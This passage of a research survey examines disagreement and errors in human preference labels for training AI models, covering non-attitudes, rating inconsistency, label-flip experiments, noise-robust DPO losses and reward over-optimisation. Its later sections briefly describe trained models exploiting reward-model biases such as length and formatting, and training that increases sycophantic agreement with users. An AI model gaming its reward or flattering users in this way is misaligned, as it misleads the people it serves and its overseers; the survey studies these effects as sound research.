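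Participants tended to give higher harm ratings if they had seen more abuse online or used social media more often, and lower ones if they were male, liberal or more educated. But the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations such as education with empathy, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

Li and colleagues fairly defend the small figure by pointing out that most of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which people's traits can't explain. But the figures would still be only about 3% and 9% of the variance that prompt features leave unexplained. Either these measures capture people's values poorly, or values account for a small part of disagreement about harm.

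A small average effect can hide large differences on particular questions. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for Bumiputera, a category covering Malays and indigenous groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported continuing the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. A split like this would barely affect an average over everyday prompts, but it matters a great deal when a chatbot answers that question.

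Chua and colleagues also argue that a question can have more than one acceptable answer within a country. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. A pipeline that keeps only the most popular answer will discard one of these dates.

To look for such cases, the researchers gave 20 Malaysians 107 prompts on sensitive local topics. Three people marked each of a prompt's three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

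The high overall acceptance rate could explain the 79%. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice would conceal, but it doesn't show that different responses appealed to different cultural perspectives.

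The paper also reports that keeping only one winner per prompt made the first response look dominant. It won on 57 prompts and the second won on 36, although the second had more acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so much of that lead may come from how the researchers broke them. The researchers didn't compare ethnic or regional groups, and some age groups had only one member.

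Individual patterns are easier to find than group ones. Li and colleagues predicted harm ratings significantly better when they adapted safety models to each person's judgements. The four labellers whom Chen and colleagues could identify from their explanations also differed in their labels. One said most often that a sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it, while another found the most contradictions. These stable habits may reflect a labeller's values, but they may also reflect strictness or a personal reading of the instructions.

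### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The clearest evidence that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from political surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers correlated only weakly with their later ones. Many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude for the question to measure.

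According to Ghafouri and colleagues, later research suggests that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Results change greatly when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Non-attitudes don't predict what people do, and they don't fit with people's views on related questions. Even well-informed people have them on questions they haven't thought about.

Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options in mind, so they build a preference when someone asks for one, from whatever seems relevant at the time. One sign of this is preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Another is that people in framing experiments choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.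 Choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, also fits this account.

A constructed preference still contains some information. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one participant asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take a position. The same labeller could give that response a high score when thinking about balance and a low score when thinking about evasiveness, and both considerations are real. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of settings, a developer could defensibly train on this as a weak preference for A. They worry that the method can't distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, or from a preference that changes with wording or order.

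This may affect preference labels less than it affects political surveys. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than judging an abstract policy.

### The same response, scored again

Labels for AI training have been tested on conversations from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote an opening message, read responses from up to four language models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains a few accidental repeats, in which the same person sent the same message more than once and got the same response from the same model.

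Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average gap was 35. One person wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor game) | 89 and 15 |
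| Constructed preference | 14 | The neutral answer about Kanye West | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The scores are facts, but the types are interpretations that Ghafouri and colleagues made by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or creative cases. This pattern follows largely from how they defined their categories, although they take it as support for them. The score of 15 for a correct answer about geocaching could also have come from a slip of the slider.

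The other responses shown could also explain some of the changes in scores. Participants scored up to four responses side by side, so a plain greeting might score 10 next to warmer ones and 100 next to a broken one. The researchers matched the message, response and model, but not the alternatives. If scores depend on the alternatives, treating them as absolute ratings would still be a problem, but it wouldn't mean the person had no preference.

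The 44 cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps and don't say how many repeated responses got similar scores. The three scores for "Hello" could also make up three of the 44 cases, since each pair differs by at least 15 points.

The paper claims more broadly that a typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. That figure seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs. Pairing the different models' responses to each opening message in Kirk and colleagues' 8,011 conversations would produce up to 48,000 pairs. If the pool arose this way, most of the "conflicts" are different scores for different responses, as a careful labeller should give.

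### The same request, reworded

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that closely resembled each other. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. On these three, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points:

| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
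|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The two risky requests had similar rates of large rating changes but very different average changes. People changed their ratings of the app question in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. The average rating of the reactor request fell by 15 points, so collecting more ratings of either wording wouldn't correct the difference.

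One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference, triggered by technical wording. Another possibility is that the person knew too little about reactors. One request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which a non-specialist might take for efficiency. A specialist might rate both the same.

In the other four pairs, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. On 7.9% of these comparisons, people rated that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpreted such reversals as non-attitudes, but only one researcher decided which prompt was worse. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about two thirds of the ratings were within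 15 points of each other, so many people saw little difference.

The paper also reports that when one person rated two similar PluriHarms prompts, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 35.7% of the time, and it counts these cases as inconsistent. That figure combines all seven pairs, including the four in which the ratings were supposed to differ. The 16.7% figure is the better measure of sensitivity to wording, though it comes from three pairs. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, which used the app question again, ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points across two reworded pairs, but only one shift was statistically significant.

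### Removing inconsistent labellers

The most widely applicable result in the paper concerns what happens when a developer removes inconsistent people. For each labeller and each theme, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of the labeller's ratings}}$$

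A value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. The half of labellers with lower values, whose ratings were more consistent, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Inconsistency therefore went with more permissive judgements, and the researchers conclude that it isn't neutral noise.

But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two labellers rate five privacy prompts, ordered from mild to severe. One gives ratings of 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random groups of each person's ratings have an average variance of 900, the inconsistency scores are 0.02 and 0.89. The second labeller looks nearly random by this formula, although they may be the only one distinguishing mild requests from severe ones. Strict labellers may also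 score lower because their ratings for serious themes bunch together near 100.

The researchers next simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five labellers for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent labellers changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, however, using the more consistent half of labellers changed the verdict on only 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using the less consistent half changed it on 11. Added together, these make about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine two separate filters.

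Each figure needs to be compared with the effect of removing half the labellers at random, which the paper doesn't report. Most of the prompts are borderline, and a verdict based on five people can easily change when their average is near 50.

Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen it out by recruiting a certain kind of person. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between people, though some of the variation between themes may reflect how widely their prompts range in severity.

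Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one. They also studied scores for single items, while most preference labels are choices between two responses. The experiments show that some people's ratings change a lot when they shouldn't, but don't show how much of an ordinary preference dataset consists of non-attitudes.

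### Three views of disagreement

People who treat disagreement as noise can hold that labellers, even careful ones, perceive a shared standard imperfectly and that most of their errors cancel out. The app question fits this view well, since many individual ratings moved by over 30 points while the average moved by about one. Majority votes also came closer to the researchers' judgements in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Traits explain little of the variation in harm ratings, so much of it could be chance. If simple averaging isn't enough, a developer can add terms for each person's leniency and each item's difficulty while keeping the basic model. The reactor question fits this view less well, because the average itself moved.

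Those who see disagreement as a sign of plural values reply that an average may match nobody's preference. If half of users want 50 words and half want 350, a 200-word response may disappoint them all. Majority voting satisfies one half and teaches the model that the other half was wrong. Annotators also had strong, opposite preferences in 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, which is hard to explain as close calls. Some disagreement may be about what an AI system should aim for, and removing it from the data doesn't resolve it. PRISM participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful responses matter, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, but their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied much more.

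Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both sides debate how to combine preferences before checking that the labels contain any. A chatbot that adapts to someone who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 isn't respecting that person's values, and keeping all such scores would preserve only an appearance of diversity. PRISM offers some further support, because the priorities participants stated in an initial survey were only weakly related to those they gave when choosing a model's response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task might explain the gap. But it is also consistent with people working out much of what they want while answering.

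Each of the three views can be right about different items. Averaging suits questions with a correct answer, keeping the disagreement suits questions about values, and neither helps with a choice between two greetings. The dispute is about how much of a typical dataset falls into each group.

### Data that would tell them apart

Most datasets have one label from each person for each item, which cannot settle the matter. Suppose a developer shows the same pairs to the same people twice. Let $c$ be self-consistency and $a$ be agreement between people. If person $i$ chooses response A with probability $p_i$, and all choices are independent, then for any pair

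$$c - a = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

When everyone has the same probability of choosing A, the variance in that probability is zero, and people agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves. When half always choose A and half always choose B, the variance is 0.25, self-consistency is 100% and agreement between people is 50%. The gap between self-consistency and agreement therefore measures lasting differences between people, excluding random changes in each person's choices.

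In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students judging chatbot responses agreed with their own judgments in a different format about as often as they agreed with other students in the same format. This gives little sign of lasting personal differences, but the comparison is rough because changing the format will have lowered the students' self-consistency.

The formula can't separate noise from the absence of a preference. Self-consistency of 68% could mean that everyone has a view and departs from it 20% of the time. It could also mean that 36% of people have firm views and the other 64% flip a coin. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because in both cases 52% of people would give the same answer three times in a row. The predictions separate at the fourth attempt, but only as 41% and 44%. A developer needs other evidence, such as reworded items and a "no preference" option:

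| Test | If it is noise | If it is plural values | If there is no settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same item again | Small changes, mostly on close calls | Each person gives the same answer | Large changes, and many people choose "no preference" if they can |
| Reword the item | Individuals change, but the average stays the same | Each person gives the same answer | Non-attitudes scatter. Constructed preferences shift together with the wording |
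| Compare people or groups | Agreement is about equal to self-consistency | Self-consistency is well above agreement, and the same differences appear on related items | Few lasting differences, and those that appear may vanish when the wording changes |

None of these tests would reveal that labellers understand "helpful" differently. If one labeller always read it as "informative" and another always read it as "supportive", both would answer consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. A developer would have to ask labellers what they took the word to mean, or define it and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

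PluriHarms already has 100 ratings for every prompt. Researchers could show the same people 40 of its prompts again a week later, with half unchanged and half reworded, and include a "no opinion" option. Independent specialists would need to confirm that each reworded prompt makes the same request as the original. To learn about preference labels, researchers would have to repeat the test with pairs of responses, because choices between two texts may be much more consistent than ratings on a slider.

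## What faulty labels do to the trained model

A reward model trains only on the recorded choice, so a slip of the mouse, a guess and a choice by someone with no real preference can all affect it in the same way. The damage depends more on whether the errors favour one kind of response than on what caused them. Random errors mostly make what the model learns less precise, but systematic errors teach it to give the favoured kind of response higher scores.

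### Random flips

Suppose labellers reverse a random share $e$ of their labels. A response A then wins the recorded comparison if the labeller prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and reverses it. If the true chance of preferring A is $p$, the recorded chance is

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

When $p$ is 0.90 and labellers reverse 20% of their labels, $p'$ is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 90% preference into a gap of 2.20 points and a 74% preference into a gap of 1.05, so the reward model learns less than half of the true gap. It still puts A ahead, because

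$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below a half, the recorded majority stays on the same side as the true one. The table shows how the example changes with the flip rate. (A labeller who guesses on 40% of pairs reverses about 20% of them, so $e$ is half the guessing rate.)

| Share of labels reversed | Recorded preference for A | Learned gap in points | Labels needed on a close pair |
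|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column gives the estimated number of labels a developer needs, relative to clean labels, to tell which of two similar responses people prefer. Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the majority's lead by $1-2e$. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. Random flips therefore increase the data needed and lower confidence in the result before they change which response comes out ahead. Most pairs in a preference dataset have only a few labels, though, so the reward model has to average out mistakes across similar pairs.

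Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. At a 20% flip rate, no response can win more than 80% of recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points. A reward model fitted to these labels will understate how much worse a terrible response is than a mediocre one.

### Biased labels

Now suppose labellers record every choice correctly, but a long response seems $b$ points better to them than it is. The score that best fits their labels is

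$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,\ell(y)$$

where $r$ is the response's quality and $\ell$ is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. These labels can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit gives no warning of the bias.

Suppose $b$ is 1 and labellers compare long and short responses of equal quality, so the true gap is zero. With 100 labels, the estimated gap will usually fall between about 0.56 and 1.44 points. With 10,000 labels, it will usually fall between 0.96 and 1.04, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to zero.

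*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers labellers whose preferences change under stress. If working conditions keep pushing judgements in one direction, averaging across labellers doesn't remove the shift, even when each person's state is independent of everyone else's. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, so it is uncertain how much stress affects the way labellers compare responses.

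### Wu's flip experiment

Wu randomly reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels in Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which were split into 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

According to curves fitted to the results, the average gap between chosen and rejected test responses halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 points at 10% flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then by 17.4 at 50%, where the model was guessing. Wu concludes that a developer who watches only accuracy could miss serious damage to the reward signal.

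Part of the shrinking gap follows from the flip formula rather than from lost information. The formula alone halves a 2.20-point gap when 18.75% of labels are flipped, and it halves even the smallest gaps when 25% are flipped. DeBERTa's result is therefore close to what a perfect fit to unlimited labels would produce. Gemma's gaps shrank less than the formula predicts, perhaps because a larger network can fit individual labels closely and keep wider gaps than the data justify.

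Halving every score doesn't change which response scores higher. In reinforcement learning, a developer can cancel the effect by also halving $\beta$, the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Changes in ranking are therefore better evidence of harm than smaller scores. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs.

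Randomly flipping labels may also make a reward model rely more on surface features. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Random flips weaken the evidence for every feature, so the rise suggests that length is easier to learn from weak evidence than quality. With 50% flipped, the correlation was 0.15 on the measure that gives 0.16 for the original labels. The paper also reports 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation.

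**Flips on close pairs.** Wu also reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both kinds of model, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model after the close pairs were reversed, and 23% after the clear ones were. This is surprising, because the usual loss gives more weight to a wrong label on a clear pair. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most of what a reward model learns.

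The experiment probably overstates the harm from uncertain labellers. Someone who can't tell two responses apart will still choose the better one about half the time, but Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the models the opposite of people's preferences on those pairs.

**Choosing the best response.** Best-of-N selection generates several responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts with a language model, used each reward model to select one response per prompt, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with the original reward model raised this score by 0.335 points over a random response. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

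A complete loss at 50% is unsurprising, since those labels contain no information. However, every reward model, including that one, gave its top choice a higher score when it had more responses to choose from. The highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of four, so a developer who tracks only the reward will see apparent progress even when the responses aren't improving.

The model that judged the choices was trained on the same dataset, so this test couldn't reveal faults already in the labels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were wrong before the added flips. The experiment also tested only selection and didn't train a language model against the damaged rewards.

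### When the kind of error matters

In an earlier experiment, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that the noise rate mattered much more than the kind of noise (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*). They used a large reward model as the source of true preferences and trained a smaller language model on those preferences with DPO. They tested three kinds of noise: random label flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors added to each response's score before choosing the winner.

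At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% noise, but made the model slightly worse when the labels were completely random. The models are several generations old, but the steeper decline at high noise fits the table of flips, where training needs 6.3 times as many labels at 30% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

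*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the effect of label errors differs greatly by kind. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons, with labels flipped either at random or depending on the length of the responses. The training methods were ordinary DPO and Dr.DPO, a version meant to resist noise. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
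|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random flips | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, length-dependent flips | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr.DPO, random flips | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr.DPO, length-dependent flips | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

These findings are compatible because the three kinds of noise in the earlier experiment are all random error, favouring no feature such as length, whereas length-dependent flips contain a pattern that a model can learn. Dr.DPO eventually ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly, so resistance to random flips doesn't guarantee resistance to bias. Ordinary DPO did better at 20% than at 10%, though, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the exact figures.

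A similar distinction helps explain why flipping labels on close pairs was especially harmful in Wu's experiment but not in the earlier one by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues made the labels on close pairs more like coin flips, so at most half were wrong on average, while Wu made all of them wrong.

Experiments also describe noise rates differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of labels with random ones. Its reward models scored 80.4% on RewardBench when 25% of labels were random, 75.7% at 50%, 72.2% at 75% and 53.2% at 100%. About half of the random labels would be correct by chance, so 50% random labels correspond to only about 25% flipped labels. Treating these percentages of random labels as flip rates would overstate the models' tolerance for flipped labels by a factor of two.

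As the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%, the score for difficult chat comparisons fell from 67.8% to 54.8%, which is close to guessing. The safety score fell slightly more, from 88.5% to 74.3%, but stayed well above chance. The reasoning score barely changed, going from 72.2% to 72.4%. These figures only partly support the paper's claim that difficult chat comparisons and reasoning were more vulnerable than safety.

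### Training only on labels that people agree on

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on the pairs with the highest agreement reduces any harm from wrong labels. Fifty people judged each pair of movements by a simulated two-legged walker, and the researchers used the majority label. They trained reward models on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or 100 with the lowest agreement. A walker scored 1 if it did as well as one trained on the task's true reward function.

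| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training the reward model on high-agreement pairs worked worse than training it on random pairs for two tasks and about equally well for the third. A majority of 50 people is fairly reliable, so selecting by agreement removed few wrong labels. It probably also removed pairs with subtle differences that the reward model needed to learn.

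The same study shows that labels don't always need to match the true reward function. In the first round, the crowd's labels matched those computed from it on only 58–75% of pairs, depending on the task, but the walkers trained on the crowd's labels did better at first than those trained on the computed labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because people could mark ties, while the computed labels never included ties. Later, when the movements were closer to the goal, walkers trained on the computed labels did better.

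Removing uncertain pairs helped in some of the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They kept only pairs whose true score gap implied at least 80% confidence, which removed over half the data. Results improved when the noise depended on the responses' scores, because wrong labels were then more common among close pairs. With random flips, the remaining pairs were wrong just as often and filtering didn't help. A very strict threshold hurt in every case because too little data remained. The researchers calculated confidence with the same reward model that supplied the true preferences, and a developer wouldn't have such an accurate measure.

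Developers can also keep contested pairs but give them less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each labeller is and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. It reports better results than standard training. Its formula still gives an evenly split pair half of the maximum weight if the pair has a predicted winner, so the model can learn from it. This weighting could help where each pair has only a few labels, because disagreement is then a better clue that the recorded winner may be wrong.

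### Losses that correct for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse its average effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the loss

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(c,j) - e\,L(j,c)}{1-2e}$$

Here $c$ is the chosen response and $j$ is the rejected one. $L(c,j)$ is the ordinary penalty for the recorded choice, and $L(j,c)$ is the penalty with the label reversed.

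Suppose A scores two points above B and people truly prefer A. The ordinary penalty is 0.13 if the label says A and 2.13 if it says B. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.54 and 2.79. Four labels in five say A, so the average is

$$0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 \approx 0.13$$

which is the penalty from a clean label. An older method, label smoothing, gives every pair the same soft label by adding the two penalties instead of subtracting one from the other:

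$$\bar L = (1-e)\,L(c,j) + e\,L(j,c)$$

Smoothing doesn't undo the flips. In the example with a true gap of 2.20 points, ordinary training on the flipped labels gives a gap of 1.05. Smoothing reduces the gap further, to 0.59, while the corrected loss restores it to 2.20. All three methods put A first.

The correction doesn't replace the lost data. For a simplified kind of language model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of the order of

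$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. Holding this limit steady at 20% flips therefore takes about 2.8 times as many pairs, the same factor as in the table.

The method assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed, whatever the prompt and responses, and that $e$ is known and below a half. In practice, the researchers choose $e$ by testing several values on held-out data. A wrong value can do harm. If labellers reverse 10% of labels, a 90% preference appears as 82%. A developer who corrects for 20% gets

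$$\frac{0.82 - 0.20}{0.60} \approx 1.03$$

No probability can exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B grows. If labellers actually reverse 30% of labels, the same correction recovers a gap of only about 1.2 points.

Correcting for randomly flipped labels can also worsen a bias. Suppose no labels are flipped, but the longer of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. Correcting for a 20% flip rate turns this into an 88.5% preference and raises the length bonus from about one point to two.

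Flip rates usually vary between pairs, since people make more mistakes on close or technical comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using features such as length. In its tests, ordinary DPO was among the methods most sensitive to flips, corrections that assume the same flip rate for every pair were moderately resilient, and the pair-specific method did best. The researchers simulated those flips, so the advantage may be smaller on real mistakes that follow a different pattern.

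*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) assumes that a model that has learned the true preferences should assign a flipped label an extremely low probability. This works best on clear pairs. If A scores four points higher than B, a label for B has a likelihood of about 2%, but if A scores only 0.2 points higher, the likelihood is 45%. The approach also offers little protection against a bias that labelers share, because a model that has learned the bias will assign the biased labels a higher probability than the correct ones.

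### Changing the data to remove a bias

A reward model that learns a shared bias is fitting its data correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) makes this point about surface features that predict the chosen response in a training set. Its method estimates how each training pair affects such a bias, reweights the pairs and retrains the reward model.

Another way is to add pairs in which the worse response has the surface feature. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, look for features that raise a reward model's score without improving the response. They keep the human-preferred response unchanged, add such a feature to the rejected one, and check that the preferred response is still better. In the Moon example, a developer could add headings and bold text to the false explanation about the Earth's shadow. Training on these pairs gives the reward model evidence that formatting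 doesn't make an answer better. The paper reports that this reduced the exploitation of surface features and largely preserved the reward models' general ability.

A developer should still decide what counts as a bias before removing it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can be short or long and still be correct. It allows rewards to vary with length, as long as extra words don't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

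### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be a poor guide for training. Training raises the probability of whatever responses score highest, including those whose scores are too high by mistake, so the responses sampled during training become less ordinary.

Suppose quality and scoring error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point. Among 64 responses, the highest score will be about 3.3 points above average. On average, half of that lead is error, even though the reward model favours no kind of response overall.

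Rare errors in the reward model can do more harm as selection becomes stronger. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that people dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. Picking the highest-scoring of four responses selects a flawed one 0.4% of the time, compared with 6% for 64 responses and 99% for 5,000. Selection therefore improves quality at first, but mostly returns flawed responses when the number to choose from is large enough. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each time a flawed response appears and earns a high reward, training makes similar responses more likely.

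Researchers call the result over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that used a fixed reward model in place of people. As training moved a language model further from its starting point, true reward first rose, then levelled off or fell. Later work found a similar rise and fall in training with DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

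Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they find that the greatest possible gain in true reward is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(qM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $q$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread in quality. $K$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(qM)$, moving the model further can't raise the limit. More comparisons raise the limit slowly. If $q$ is 1%, going from 100,000 to 10 million comparisons raises it by about 29%.

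They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 of its choices. The best true reward grew slowly with the number of labels, much as the formula predicts. The same trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise had changed 33.6% of the labels. The noise may still have lowered the reward, because a similar trend can start from a lower point. The noise was concentrated on close pairs and favoured no surface feature, so the result doesn't cover biased labels.

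Bias is easier to exploit than random error because a preference for length or flattery can raise the language model's reward on almost every prompt, whereas a scoring error on one response helps it on only one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise Shapira and colleagues' proof about sycophancy, which shows that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with the user if the starting model's agreeable responses receive higher average rewards than its other responses.

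Even a small bias can have a large effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that a rule of preferring longer responses matches about 57% of human choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 57% of the time, which gives length a bonus of 0.28 points. If half of a language model's responses are long before training, the best policy under the usual penalty changes the odds of a long response by

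$$e^{0.28/\beta}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 17, and 94% of responses become long. The labellers had only a slight preference, but the trained model writes long responses nearly every time.

Penalising length alone may not solve this. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias causes training to push the model towards others, such as formatting or agreement with the user. A developer who corrects for length therefore has to check the retrained model's responses for other features that raise the reward without improving the answer.

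## Recruiting, instructing and checking labellers

To correct faulty labels during training, a developer needs to know how often labels are wrong or which feature biases them, and a finished dataset rarely shows either. The people running a labelling project can find out more easily, because they can choose the labellers, ask them the same question twice and talk to them about their answers. HelpSteer3-Preference is a useful example to follow from start to finish because Wang and colleagues published its guidelines in full.

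### Writing the guidelines

The guidelines first list eleven kinds of prompt that labellers should flag and skip. These include prompts that contain personal data, ask for unsafe content, or ask for medical, legal or financial advice. The rules also cover requests for fiction, such as a novelist asking how a character could build a bomb. Other flags keep prompts away from labellers who can't judge the responses. For example, labellers in the general group had to skip prompts that involved non-trivial code. Because of these rules, a reward model can learn very little from the dataset about medical advice or dangerous requests, where a bad response could do the most harm.

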